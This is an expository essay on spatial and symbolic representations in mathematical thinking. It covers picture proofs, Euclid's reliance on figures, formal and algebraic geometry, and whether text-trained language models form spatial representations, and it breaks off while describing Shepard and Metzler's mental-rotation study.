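# Spatial and symbolic representations in mathematical thinking, and whether language models can learn spatial ones from text

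## What spatial and symbolic representations are

Mathematical thinking uses two broad kinds of representation, symbolic and spatial. Symbolic representations, such as equations and sentences, stand for things by convention, and people work with them by applying rules. Spatial representations, such as a sketch of a triangle or a remembered route through a building, carry information in the arrangement of their parts. Mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how much each kind contributes to discovering and proving theorems. Language models, which are computer systems that learn by predicting written text, raise the further question of whether a system trained only on text can form spatial representations.

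### One fact, shown two ways

The first n odd numbers always sum to n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One way to see why is to build a square of dots out of L-shaped layers. In the grid below, each numeral marks one dot and shows which layer the dot belongs to.

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The 1 in the bottom-left corner is a square of side one. Three 2s wrap around it to make a square of side two, five 3s wrap around that, and seven 4s complete the grid. Each new layer covers the top of the existing square, its right-hand side and the corner between them. Going from side n to side n + 1 therefore takes n + n + 1 = 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. The picture is usually attributed to Nicomachus of Gerasa, around 100 CE (Sangwin and Tanswell, *Developing new picture proofs*).

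The other way is induction, which proves a statement for the number 1 and then proves that whenever it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1. A school student sent a version to NRICH, a mathematics teaching website. For k = 1 the claim is 1 = 1², which is true. If 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k² for some k, then adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to both sides gives k² + 2k + 1 on the right, which equals (k + 1)². Since the claim holds for 1, it also holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every positive whole number.

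Sangwin and Tanswell point out that both arguments rest on the same observation, that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1. In the grid argument, the reader looks at how an L fits around a square, while in the induction the reader expands a bracket by rule and need not think about shapes.

Translating an idea from one form to the other is less mechanical than this pair suggests. Sangwin and Tanswell took another picture proof of the same theorem, built from zigzags of dots, and each separately tried to write an algebraic version. They produced two substantially different proofs, and a reader later noticed that one worked only for even n. The trial involved only two people and one picture, but it shows that the same picture can lead to different algebraic proofs.

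### Symbolic, spatial and pictorial

A symbolic representation, which philosophers also call propositional, is a structured string or statement. Its parts refer to things by convention, and people or machines manipulate it by rules. For example, "2k + 1" can represent an odd number, but its shape does not resemble one, and another letter would work as well as k.

A spatial representation is an internal state, in a person or a machine, whose parts are related in ways that mirror distances, directions or shapes. A pictorial (or visual) representation is a spatial representation in the format of an image. Besides a layout, it has an appearance, with a viewpoint, colours and lines of some thickness. Diagrams on paper are external counterparts of these internal states.

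Spatial thinking doesn't require mental pictures. Someone crossing a familiar room in the dark relies on knowing where the table is, whether or not they picture it, and a blind person can learn the same layout by walking and touch. *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof* (Cain, 2018) uses a narrower definition that ties spatial thinking to visual images, but its examples distinguish spatial thinking from drawing diagrams. Algebraists often prove results by following arrows around a diagram of objects and the maps between them. The proof doesn't depend on the diagram's layout, so it would stay the same if they scattered the objects and let the arrows cross, or replaced the diagram with a list of equations.

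His opposite case comes from Hex, a game in which two players, black and white, each try to connect their own two sides of a board of hexagons. The theorem is that a full board always contains a winning connection. David Gale's proof follows a path along the edges of the cells, with black always on its left and white on its right, until it leaves the board. The proof can be written without a figure, but the reader has to follow the turns and see that the cells beside the path link up.

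A coordinate pair such as "(3, 2)" is symbolic because its digits refer by convention, but it also specifies an exact position. A system that reads a list of coordinates has a spatial representation only if the relations among its internal states for the points match the relations among the points themselves, so merely storing the digits is not enough.

### The same information, different amounts of work

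A list of coordinates and a drawing can specify the same figure but may differ in how easily someone can make inferences from them. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. Larkin and Simon conceded that "quick" and "easy" are imprecise, because both depend on the operations available to whoever is solving the problem.

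They illustrated the idea with a problem involving three pulleys, some ropes and two weights. The task is to find the ratio of the weights that keeps everything still. They wrote the facts once as a plain list of statements and once with each fact filed under a location in the plane. The same four rules of physics, applied in the same seven steps, gave the same answer from both versions, that the second weight is five times the first. But the list took much more searching. Solving the problem from it required considering 138 elements, because the facts needed for a single step were far apart and because checking that no other rope held a weight required reading the whole list. When the facts were filed by location, the next one needed was nearly always at the current location or an adjacent one.

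The figure of 138 comes from a model that assumes a simple rule for moving attention down the list. Larkin and Simon did not time anybody, and a more efficient search would lower the number. They also found that diagrams help with recognition. Anyone who draws a line cutting two parallel lines can see the eight angles this creates, even though a sentence stating that the line cuts them doesn't mention the angles.

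Diagrams are not always better. Larkin and Simon noted that a diagram is useless to a student who lacks the rules for drawing physical conclusions from it. A formula can also be easier to use than a diagram. The formula immediately gives the sum of the first thousand odd numbers as 1,000,000, whereas counting that many dots would be impractical.

Larkin and Simon analyzed only representations on paper, though *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces their analysis to the "imagery debate" of the 1970s over whether the mind contains image-like representations. A machine, too, may be given a written description that contains every fact about a shape and still have to do a lot of work to use it. Showing that text contains spatial information therefore does not show that a system trained on text can reason with that information easily.

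### Mirroring relations without resembling things

In the standard account, which the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave in 1970, internal states have spatial structure when the relations among them match the relations among the things they represent. Shepard and Chipman called this match a *second-order isomorphism*. The internal state for a square, for example, need not be square, but it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash. In one experiment, they asked people to judge how alike the shapes of US states were, first from the names alone and then from outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed.

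Let d(A, B) be the distance between towns A and B, and let D(A, B) be the distance between the internal states for those towns, on whatever measure suits the system. In a strict match, D is proportional to d. A weaker match preserves only the order of the distances, so whenever A is closer to B than to C, the state for A is closer to the state for B than to the state for C. The weaker match is still useful because a researcher can recover the layout of enough points quite closely from the rank order of all the distances among them, apart from the layout's overall size and orientation.

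*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) applies Shepard and Chipman's idea to language models. It compares only the rank order of distances, because a model's internal states lie on surfaces that curve more than the concepts seem to require, and this extra curvature distorts the distances but preserves their order.

Shepard thought that relations among objects people imagine must to some degree mirror relations among the same objects when people perceive them. According to *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, he supported this view with his experiments on mental rotation, in which people decide whether two shapes match by imagining one of them turned.

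A second-order match can mirror many kinds of relations, but it counts as a spatial representation only when those relations are spatial. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that people's judgements of similarity between descriptions in language predicted brain responses, even when those people had not yet seen the pictures described. This is good evidence that words can carry relational structure that vision also carries. But the relations in this case are similarities between concepts, and two scenes can be similar in meaning while having completely different layouts.

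### How mathematicians describe their own thinking

Mathematicians noticed that some of them think in pictures and others in symbols long before psychologists had terms for the difference. In *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, Poincaré (1905) divided mathematicians into logicians, who advance step by step, and intuitive thinkers, who reach results quickly but sometimes on insecure grounds. He contrasted Karl Weierstrass, whose books contain no figures, with Bernhard Riemann, who turned to geometry at once. He also described how Felix Klein approached the question of whether a certain kind of function always exists on a given abstract surface. Klein imagined that the surface was made of metal and that two of its points were connected to a battery. He reasoned that current must flow and that its distribution over the surface would define the function.

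This is geometric intuition, a judgement about shape or space that someone reaches without an explicit derivation. Poincaré thought some intuition was not spatial. He attributed the principle of induction to an "intuition of pure number", and he described Charles Hermite as an inventive mathematician who never called up a sensory image in conversation. On Poincaré's account, the induction proof above also rests on intuition, though not the spatial kind.

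In the 1940s Jacques Hadamard asked mathematicians working in America how they thought. Practically all of them avoided mental words and precise signs and used "vague images" (quoted in Cain). When Hadamard himself followed Euclid's proof that there is a prime larger than 11, he pictured a confused mass for the primes up to 11, a distant point for their product, a second point just beyond it for the product plus one, and a place somewhere between the mass and the first point for the new prime. The image did not represent divisibility, but he thought it kept the steps of the argument together. Albert Einstein told him that words seemed to play no part in his own thinking, that its elements were visual and sometimes muscular, and that he had to search laboriously for words afterwards.

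George Birkhoff and G. H. Hardy were exceptions. Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols and worked on them mentally, which is symbolic thinking in a pictorial format. Hardy, whom Cain also quotes, thought "almost entirely in words and formulae". All of this is self-report from eminent people, and it cannot establish that their reasoning relied on the images.

William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) replaces the two-way division with six mental faculties that mathematicians use: language; vision together with the spatial and movement senses; logic; intuition, association and metaphor; trained responses to familiar stimuli; and a sense of process and time. One person can understand the same concept in several of these ways. For example, the derivative of a function is a rule for rewriting symbols, the slope of a tangent line and an instantaneous speed. Thurston remarked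 that the differences begin to disappear once people translate these ideas into formal definitions. He also observed that people are good at taking in spatial information but poor at turning their spatial understanding back into a flat image, so mathematicians have fewer and worse figures in their papers than in their heads. If he is right, written mathematics underrepresents the spatial thinking behind it, and so does the material available to anything that learns mathematics from writing alone.

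Thurston had a stake in the matter because he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his work in an article critical of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this. It also warns against telling the history of visual mathematics through famous names, as any account running from Poincaré to Thurston does.

### Language models, and what counts as text

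A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next token of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model first looks up an *embedding* for each token, which is a list of numbers (a vector) fixed during training. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers, and each layer recalculates them using the surrounding text. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is an *activation*. The word "bank" always has the same embedding, but its activations after "river" differ from its activations after "savings".

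Distances and directions between vectors are well defined, so embeddings and activations are natural places to look for a match of Shepard and Chipman's kind. Researchers rely on two main tools. A *linear probe* is a simple regression that predicts a quantity from activations. For example, a researcher might collect a model's activations for a thousand city names, use some of them to fit a formula that predicts latitude, and test it on the rest. A *causal intervention* changes an activation and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. A researcher who has found what looks like a north–south direction could push the activation for "Madrid" northwards and see whether the model now places the city further north. An intervention is needed to show that the information affects the model's output, because a successful probe shows only that the activations contain it.

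A model's training data matters as much as what researchers find inside it. A text-only model is one trained without images, sound or video, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) or Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Most leading models today are multimodal. Developers also train them on photographs, charts and screenshots because users want help with those. Such a model is still multimodal when someone types a question without attaching a picture. Its answer may draw on what it learned from images, so researchers cannot use its successes to show what text alone can teach.

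"Text" also includes more than prose. The training data of a text-only model may include tables of latitudes and longitudes, chess games in notation, computer code, and commands for drawing a circle of radius 2 at the point (3, 5). The grid of numerals above is text too. A human reader sees it as a square, while a language model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which the numeral directly above each one comes four numerals earlier. The sequence contains all the information about the layout, but a model has to work out which dots are neighbours, much as the solver of the pulley problem had to search a list.

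### Three questions to ask of a spatial representation

A representation is spatial if its structure mirrors the space it represents. A system could store "Oslo is north of Rome" and ten thousand similar sentences, and answer many questions correctly, without any internal arrangement that corresponds to a map. Evidence of such an arrangement must concern relations among many internal states at once, and it must hold for places or shapes that were not used to fit the probe.

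Activations contain a good deal of information that makes no difference to the output, and a probe detects this as readily as information that does. To test whether the system uses a structure, researchers can predict how altering it will change the answers, then alter it and check.

One test is whether the system can transform the representation to answer a new question. For example, it could be asked where the single dot of the first layer goes when the grid of dots is rotated a quarter turn clockwise (it moves from the bottom left to the top left). That question might have appeared in a model's training text, so a fair test needs arrangements that nobody is likely to have written down. Even then, the system could get the right answer by symbolic calculation alone, since a clockwise quarter turn about the centre sends the point (x, y) to (y, −x), and applying that rule doesn't require imagining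 a turn. Distinguishing spatial from symbolic reasoning takes evidence about how the system reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

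## What diagrams contribute to proofs, and how geometry is done without them

Studies of what diagrams do in a proof usually start with Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from about 300 BCE. Its geometrical arguments come with figures, and mathematicians treated these arguments as models of rigour for two thousand years. In the nineteenth century, many came to think that the figures hid gaps in the arguments. Mathematicians have since found several ways to do geometry without figures, and logicians have worked out what the figures contributed to Euclid's proofs.

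### A step that depends on the figure

The first proposition of the *Elements* shows how to build an equilateral triangle on a given line segment AB.

1. Draw the circle with centre A that passes through B.
2. Draw the circle with centre B that passes through A.
3. Choose a point C where the circles cross, and join it to A and to B.
4. AC equals AB, because both are radii of the first circle.
5. BC equals AB, because both are radii of the second circle.
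6. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, so all three sides are equal.

Euclid's postulates let the reader draw the lines and circles, his definition of a circle gives the equal radii, and step 6 uses one of his "common notions". But nothing he wrote guarantees that the circles meet. Clark University's *Proposition 1*, an annotated edition of the proof, points out that the only postulate that yields a new point is the one about parallel lines, which is no help here. Readers accept step 3 because they can see the circles cross in the figure.

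Coordinates show that the gap is real. Let A be (0, 0) and B be (2, 0). The circles are x² + y² = 4 and (x − 2)² + y² = 4, and subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1, so y² = 3. The crossing points are (1, √3) and (1, −√3), and √3 cannot be written as a fraction. In a plane whose only points have whole numbers or fractions as coordinates, the two circles pass through each other without sharing a point. Euclid's five postulates do not rule out such a plane. A drawing of it would look the same as a drawing of the ordinary plane, because the missing points leave no holes wide enough to see.

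The proof had critics in antiquity too. In the early first century BCE, the Epicurean philosopher Zeno of Sidon objected that the lines from A and B might merge before they reach C and share a final segment. The triangle they enclosed would then have only two equal sides. To rule this out, Euclid needed to assume that two different straight lines can meet only once, which is also obvious from any figure.

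### What Euclid took from figures and what he didn't

If Euclid's readers were relying on pictures, it is surprising that they so rarely disagreed about which proofs were correct. The philosopher Ken Manders offered an explanation in *The Euclidean Diagram*, which circulated from 1995 and was published in 2008. He divided the claims in Euclid's proofs into *exact* and *co-exact* ones. Exact claims, such as that two lengths or two angles are equal, become false if the figure changes even slightly. Co-exact claims, such as that two circles cross or that one angle lies inside another, remain true when someone draws the figure a little badly. Manders observed that Euclid takes only co-exact claims from the figure and justifies every exact claim in the text.

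In the first proposition, the crossing of the circles is co-exact and the equality of the sides is exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001, revised 2025) works through a longer example, Proposition 16 of the first book. Euclid extends the side BC of a triangle ABC to a point D. To prove that the outside angle ACD is greater than the angle at A, he marks the midpoint E of AC and extends BE by its own length to F. Matching triangles then show that the angle at A equals angle ACF. Euclid argues for each of these equalities, but at the end he asserts without argument that ACD is greater than ACF, because ACF lies inside ACD in the figure.

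Two people looking at a rough sketch can agree on whether one angle contains another, but they cannot tell by eye whether two separate angles are exactly equal. Old manuscripts fit this account. The historian Ken Saito found that early copies of the *Elements* often illustrate a theorem about parallelograms with a rectangle or even a square, which would mislead anyone who tried to read lengths and angles from the figure.

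Readers can't infer every co-exact feature from a figure, however. Suppose a line L passes through points a and b, points c and d lie on opposite sides of L, and the line through c and d crosses L at e. Then e must lie between c and d. In most sketches e also lies between a and b, but the instructions don't require this. Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008), in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, used this example to show that whether an inference is permissible depends on the figure's construction as well as its appearance. They tried the puzzle on non-mathematical friends and relatives, who did not find the expected answers intuitively clear. The trial was informal, but it suggests that reading a geometrical diagram is partly a learned skill.

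*On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid's Elements book I* (Błaszczyk and Petiurenko, 2022) challenges Manders's distinction with diagrams of a "semi-Euclidean" plane, in which lines are straight and angles are equal where they should be, but the parallel postulate fails. Parallel lines are difficult for any account based on figures, because a finite drawing cannot show that two lines never meet. Avigad and colleagues note that parallelism is one of the few co-exact facts Euclid states in the text.

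### Turning the figure into rules

Avigad, Dean and Mumma turned Manders's account into a formal system called E. It describes figures using a short list of relations, such as a point being *on* a line or circle, *inside* a circle, *between* two other points, or on the *same side* of a line as another point. Separate statements compare lengths, angles and areas. Some rules introduce new points, lines and circles. Others derive new facts about position from known ones, or new facts about size from known ones, and "transfer" rules connect the two kinds of facts.

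In E, the proof of Euclid's first proposition starts with the circle α, centred at a and passing through b, and the circle β, centred at b and passing through a. A centre lies inside its circle, so a is inside α and on β, while b is inside β and on α. E has a rule that two circles intersect if one point lies inside the first and on the second, and another lies on the first and inside the second. Another rule then lets the prover pick a crossing point c. Points on a circle are equally far from its centre, so a transfer rule gives ac equal to ab and bc equal to ba, and the laws of equality then make all three sides equal. Euclid's readers saw from the figure that the circles intersect, whereas E assumes it explicitly. The assumption is false in the plane whose points have only fractions as coordinates, so E describes a plane with more points.

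The system also has to limit what a reader can infer directly from a diagram. E lets the prover chain its rules about position together and run them backwards, but any split into cases, such as "either c is to the left of the line or it is to the right", must be written out, as Euclid usually does. This restriction also keeps checking manageable, because the time needed to find out whether a fact follows directly grows only as a power of the number of points, lines and circles. If the rules allowed hidden cases, the problem would be NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

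Euclid occasionally omits a proof that E requires. To bisect an angle, he builds an equilateral triangle and assumes that its far corner falls inside the angle, whereas E requires a proof that it can't fall outside. Euclid and E both include a proof that a chord lies inside its circle, although a reader might expect to take that from the figure.

E contains no pictures. Avigad and colleagues use "diagram" to mean a list of statements that follow from the construction, so everything a figure contributes to the logic of these proofs can also be put into words. They suggest covering Euclid's figures and reading only the text. The figure is usually easy to reconstruct, but most readers find themselves trying to imagine it anyway. Avigad and colleagues deliberately did not address why.

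Two related systems keep the drawings. Nathaniel Miller's FG uses topological sketches, and the prover must draw every arrangement a construction could produce, of which there can be a great many. John Mumma's Eu uses a single diagram on a grid, with rules for which of its features the prover may rely on.

### Free rides and their price

Figures are convenient partly because of what Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *Surrogate reasoning*, called a "free ride", in which someone draws the premises and a conclusion appears in the drawing without further work. Shimojima, in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, illustrated this with a table of printers and their functions. Printer A has only functions F1 and F3, B has only F3 and F4, and C has only F1, F3 and F6.

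```
     F1   F2   F3   F4   F5   F6
A    o         o
B              o    o
C    o         o              o
```

Anyone who fills in the table can see at once that no printer has F2 and that every printer has F3, though neither fact was among the premises. Someone working from the three sentences would have to check each one. Drawing Euclid's two circles gives the same kind of free ride, because nobody can draw them on paper without making them cross.

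The table cannot show that exactly two printers have F1 without also showing which two and filling in every other cell. Shimojima called this over-specificity, and argued that it has the same source as the free rides, since each complete table corresponds to one complete state of affairs. Geometrical figures have the same limitation, because a drawn triangle always has particular angles, while a sentence can simply mention "a triangle".

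Drawings can also force a conclusion that doesn't follow. Logic textbooks often represent sets by overlapping circles. A theorem of Eduard Helly implies that if every three of four circular regions in the plane have a point in common, then all four do. Sets needn't behave this way. Any three of the sets {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3} share a member, but no number belongs to all four. Anyone who drew these sets as circles would have to show a region common to all four, and might wrongly conclude that the sets had a common member.

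### Where pictures mislead

One wrong co-exact detail can lead to a false conclusion, as in a well-known false proof that every triangle ABC is isosceles, meaning that two of its sides are equal. The proof starts with the line that bisects the angle at A and the line that crosses BC at right angles through its midpoint. If these lines coincide or never meet, AB and AC are easily shown to be equal. Otherwise they meet at a point P, and the perpendiculars from P to AB and AC meet those sides at F and E respectively.

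P lies on the angle bisector, so PF = PE and AF = AE. It also lies on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so PB = PC. The right-angled triangles PFB and PEC therefore have equal longest sides and another pair of equal sides, so FB = EC. Then AB = AF + FB = AE + EC = AC.

A numerical example shows the error. Take A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 3). The two lines meet at P = (3.5, 3.5), which is outside the triangle. F is at (3.5, 0), between A and B, but E is at (0, 3.5), beyond C. All the equalities in the argument are correct, since AF and AE are both 3.5, and FB and EC are both 0.5. But AB is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, while AC is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The final sum assumes that E lies between A and C, as it does in the usual sketch, where P is inside the triangle. In the formal system E, the prover could add AE and EC only after establishing that the point E lies between A and C, which the construction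 doesn't imply.

*The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015), from the same encyclopedia as the entry on diagrams, treats such false drawings as fairly rare and avoidable, and considers unwarranted generalisation a greater danger. For instance, a perpendicular dropped from a corner of an acute triangle lands on the opposite side, but in an obtuse triangle it may land outside. Professionals make this kind of mistake too. In 1813 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published an argument about polygons in which he changed the angles one at a time. The argument was invalid because he overlooked that changing a single angle can push a corner inwards.

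Intuition can mislead us in a different way about spaces that nobody can draw. Four discs of radius 1, centred at (±1, ±1), just fit inside a square of side 4 centred on the origin, leaving room in the middle for a small disc that touches all four. In three dimensions, eight balls of radius 1, centred at (±1, ±1, ±1), fit inside a cube in the same way, with a small ball in the middle. Most people would expect the central ball to stay inside the cube in any number of dimensions, because the other balls seem to enclose it.

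By Pythagoras's theorem, the centre of each unit ball in d dimensions is √(1² + … + 1²) = √d from the origin, so the central ball has radius √d − 1. This radius is about 0.41 in two dimensions and 0.73 in three. In four dimensions the central ball is as large as the others. In nine its radius is 2, so it touches the faces of the cube, and in ten its radius is about 2.16, so it extends outside the cube.

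It can do so because the unit balls leave the middle of each face uncovered. The centre of a face, such as (2, 0, …, 0), is also √d away from the nearest ball centres, so the gap there grows as fast as the gap at the centre of the cube. We can't foresee this from geometric intuition formed in three dimensions, but the algebra is the same whether d is 3 or 300.

### Doing geometry with symbols

René Descartes made this sort of calculation possible in *La Géométrie* (1637), where he represented lengths by letters and curves by equations. In the modern version, a point in the plane is a pair of numbers, a line is an equation such as ax + by = c, and a circle is (x − h)² + (y − k)² = r². Two curves meet exactly when their equations have a common solution. Whether the two circles in Euclid's first proposition meet depends on whether 3 has a square root.

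In his *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), David Hilbert instead stated axioms about points, lines and planes without defining these words, so that a proof could use only the properties given in the axioms. He reportedly remarked that one should be able to replace the words with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". His axioms included facts that Euclid's readers had taken from figures. One of them, which he adopted from Moritz Pasch, is that a line entering a triangle through one side must leave through one of the other two sides or the corner where they meet. Pasch had written that a real demonstration must be "completely independent of the figure".

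Leaving the words uninterpreted also let Hilbert prove that some statements don't follow from a given set of axioms, by finding objects that satisfy the axioms but not the statement. The plane of fractions, for example, shows that Euclid's postulates don't guarantee that the circles cross. A drawing can't show this, because a drawing of that plane looks the same as one of the ordinary plane.

Alfred Tarski found a mechanical procedure that decides whether any statement of elementary geometry is true. His axioms use only two basic relations, "B is between A and C" and "A is as far from B as C is from D". The procedure translates a statement into equations and inequalities between real numbers, then removes phrases such as "there is a number x" one at a time. For example, "there is a number x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes "b² is at least 4c", which no longer mentions x. Once no variables are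 left, the statement is a comparison of particular numbers that anyone can check by arithmetic.

An elementary statement may refer to all points, but not to all whole numbers or all possible sets of points, so Tarski's procedure cannot decide a theorem about polygons with any number of sides unless the number is fixed first. The procedure works for the plane whose coordinates are the real numbers, but Martin Ziegler showed that no procedure can decide which statements hold in every plane that allows ruler-and-compass constructions. Avigad and colleagues reported that even later versions of Tarski's procedure took too long in practice for very simple geometrical theorems.

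In the 1970s Wu Wen-tsün developed an algebraic method that is much faster. A small example is the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half. Put the corners at (0, 0), (u, 0), (u + v, w) and (v, w), and let the diagonals cross at (x, y). Since the crossing point lies on both diagonals, two equations hold:

- xw − y(u + v) = 0
- (x − u)w − y(v − u) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes x and leaves u(w − 2y) = 0, so y is half of w, provided u is not zero. Substituting this into the first equation gives x as half of u + v, provided w is not zero. The crossing point is therefore the midpoint of both diagonals. Wu's method does this systematically. It arranges the assumptions so that each equation introduces one new unknown, then divides the conclusion by each equation in turn. A remainder of zero means the theorem holds whenever certain quantities,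 here u and w, are not zero.

Those conditions are useful in themselves because they rule out collapsed figures. If u or w were zero, the parallelogram would collapse onto a line. Euclid rarely mentions such cases, and Wu thought that Euclid's style of proof could never be fully rigorous, because nobody can tell in advance whether a collapsed figure will arise partway through a proof. Avigad and colleagues replied that this overstates the problem for the *Elements*, where they found no proof that needed substantial changes. They called Wu's method "stunningly successful" on many difficult theorems, but it works with equations and cannot express that one point lies between two others or that one angle is greater than another, so it cannot handle much of the *Elements*, including Proposition 16.

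### One theorem proved twice

One theorem illustrates the difference between the two styles. If AB is a diameter of a circle and C is any other point on the circle, then angle ACB is a right angle.

A proof by coordinates puts the centre at the origin, with A = (−r, 0), B = (r, 0) and C = (x, y), so that x² + y² = r². The steps from A to C and from B to C are (x + r, y) and (x − r, y). Two directions are perpendicular when the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero. For these two, the sum is (x + r)(x − r) + y² = x² + y² − r², which is zero because C is on the circle.

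The traditional, or *synthetic*, proof draws a line from C to the centre O. This makes two triangles, AOC and BOC, each with two sides equal to the radius. Triangles with two equal sides have two equal angles, so the angle at A equals angle ACO (both are p), and the angle at B equals angle BCO (both are q). The angle at C is therefore p + q. The angles of the whole triangle add up to p + q + (p + q) = 180°, so the angle at C is 90°.

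The calculation needs no ingenuity once the coordinates are in place. It also proves the converse, because if the angle at C is a right angle, x² + y² − r² is zero, so C is on the circle. With more coordinates, the same line of algebra proves the theorem for a sphere in any number of dimensions. But someone could check every step without noticing the two triangles that make the result unsurprising.

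The synthetic proof depends on the idea of drawing OC, which isn't part of the theorem's statement. It also uses a co-exact fact, that O lies between A and B, so that OC splits the angle at C into p and q. But it leads to a more general theorem that would be hard to guess from the coordinates, that an arc always looks twice as wide from the centre as from a point on the rest of the circle. The proof of that theorem starts with the fact that the angles at O are twice the angles at A and B.

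### Can a diagram be part of a proof?

Many mathematicians have concluded that diagrams are useful but dispensable. Leibniz wrote that "it is not the figures which furnish the proof with geometers", and that the argument would hold without them. Edmund Landau's 1934 calculus textbook has no figures. The philosopher Neil Tennant argued in 1986 that a diagram has no proper place in a proof, because a proof consists only of sentences.

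James Robert Brown defended the opposite view, that some pictures are proofs on their own. His main example is the intermediate value theorem, according to which a continuous function that is negative at one number and positive at another equals zero somewhere in between. Brown thought anyone could see that the graph must cross the horizontal axis, since it runs from below the axis to above it. Bernard Bolzano had proved the theorem without diagrams in 1817 by assuming that the number line has no gaps. In Brown's view, we already know the theorem from the picture, and Bolzano's argument mainly gives us a reason to trust its assumption.

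Marcus Giaquinto replied that the picture doesn't establish this much. For fractions between 0 and 2, x² − 2 runs from −2 to 2 and its graph appears to cross the axis, but no fraction makes it zero, because √2 isn't a fraction. Euclid's first proposition has the same gap. Some continuous functions also can't be graphed accurately, such as x · sin(1/x), which oscillates infinitely often near zero. Giaquinto's objection refutes the claim that the picture alone is enough, since the same picture fits a case where the conclusion is false.

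Diagrams can still be part of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on visual thinking distinguishes thinking that a reader could leave out of a proof from thinking that the reader could only replace with something else. In Miller's system, the lines of a proof are diagrams, and readers follow the proof by checking that each diagram results from a permitted change to the last, so they couldn't follow it without the diagrams. Tennant's definition is also too narrow on this account, because a string of sentences is a proof only once someone has interpreted it and shown that the rules are reliable, and diagrams can meet the same conditions.

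Knot theory provides an example outside formal systems. A knot diagram is a flat picture of a closed loop that shows which strand passes over at each crossing. Someone can "colour" it by giving each unbroken stretch one of three colours, using at least two colours overall, so that the stretches meeting at each crossing are all the same colour or all different. If one diagram of a knot can be coloured, so can every other diagram of it. A plain loop has only one stretch, so it cannot be coloured. The trefoil, the simplest real knot, has three stretches, and checking the three crossings in its diagram shows that giving each stretch its own colour follows the rule. The trefoil can therefore be coloured, which proves that it can never be untied into a plain loop.

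According to the entry, replacing this act of looking would change the proof. That depends on what counts as the same proof, and the entry also states that this question has no single answer. A computer could check the colouring from a list of which stretches meet at each crossing. Mathematicians would disagree about whether this is the same proof in another notation or a different proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on diagrams describes a middle position held by Silvia De Toffoli, who treats mathematical diagrams as a kind of notation. On her view, a diagram can serve in a proof only if people can identify, reproduce and productively manipulate its meaningful features, and can state in sentences what those features mean and what each manipulation does. Brendan Larvor holds that practices such as Euclid's have their own logic, so he doesn't think the translation into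 sentences is necessary. For De Toffoli, a system like E supports Euclid's use of figures instead of making it obsolete.

It is hard to establish a general theorem from a single picture. The grid of dots for the sum of odd numbers, for example, has only four layers, but the theorem covers every whole number. On a strict view, someone convinced by the grid has a proof only after explicitly checking that the method of adding layers always works. On a more relaxed view, it is enough that the person would have noticed if the method failed for some numbers. The entry on visual thinking leaves the choice open. The strict view has the advantage that other people can inspect an explicit check more easily than they can tell whether someone would have noticed a failure.

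### Proving theorems and finding them

The symbolic methods show that large parts of geometry don't logically need figures, but they reveal much less about how anyone finds a theorem. Tarski's procedure and Wu's method both test a statement that somebody has already chosen, and neither indicates which true statements are interesting. Avigad and colleagues are explicit that their work on E shows how to check Euclid's inferences once the construction is in place, but does not address how a system might come up with the construction, such as adding the line OC in the circle theorem. AI systems such as AlphaGeometry use a language model to suggest additions of this kind.

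Giaquinto, in *Visual thinking in mathematics*, argues that pictures are often a means of discovery even when they fall short of proof. In one example from the encyclopedia, two positive numbers x and y have a fixed product k, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. A graph suggests this, because the curve xy = k seems to touch the line x + y = 2√k at one point and otherwise stay above it. The graph doesn't prove this, since the curve might dip below the line by an amount too small to see. But it suggests what to prove, namely that k/x is never less than 2√k − x. Multiplying by x and rearranging gives (x − √k)² ≥ 0, which is true because a square is never negative.

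Here the picture suggested the result, which algebra then proved. Somebody could also have found it by algebra alone, by noticing that (x + y)² = (x − y)² + 4xy, so for a fixed xy the sum is smallest when x = y. Examples like these show that a person could reach a theorem through a picture, but not how often mathematicians do, or whether people who are better at picturing shapes are better at mathematics.

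## How people reason about space, and whether it helps them learn mathematics

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied spatial thinking by timing people's answers to questions about objects they have to imagine. The results contributed to a long dispute about whether mental images are more like pictures or more like descriptions. Other researchers have asked whether people who do well on spatial tasks also do well in mathematics, and whether training children on spatial tasks improves their arithmetic.

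### Turning shapes in the mind

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, asked eight adults to compare pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the objects had the same shape and differed at most in orientation. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, usually rotated as well. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could while making as few mistakes as possible. Each person judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions.

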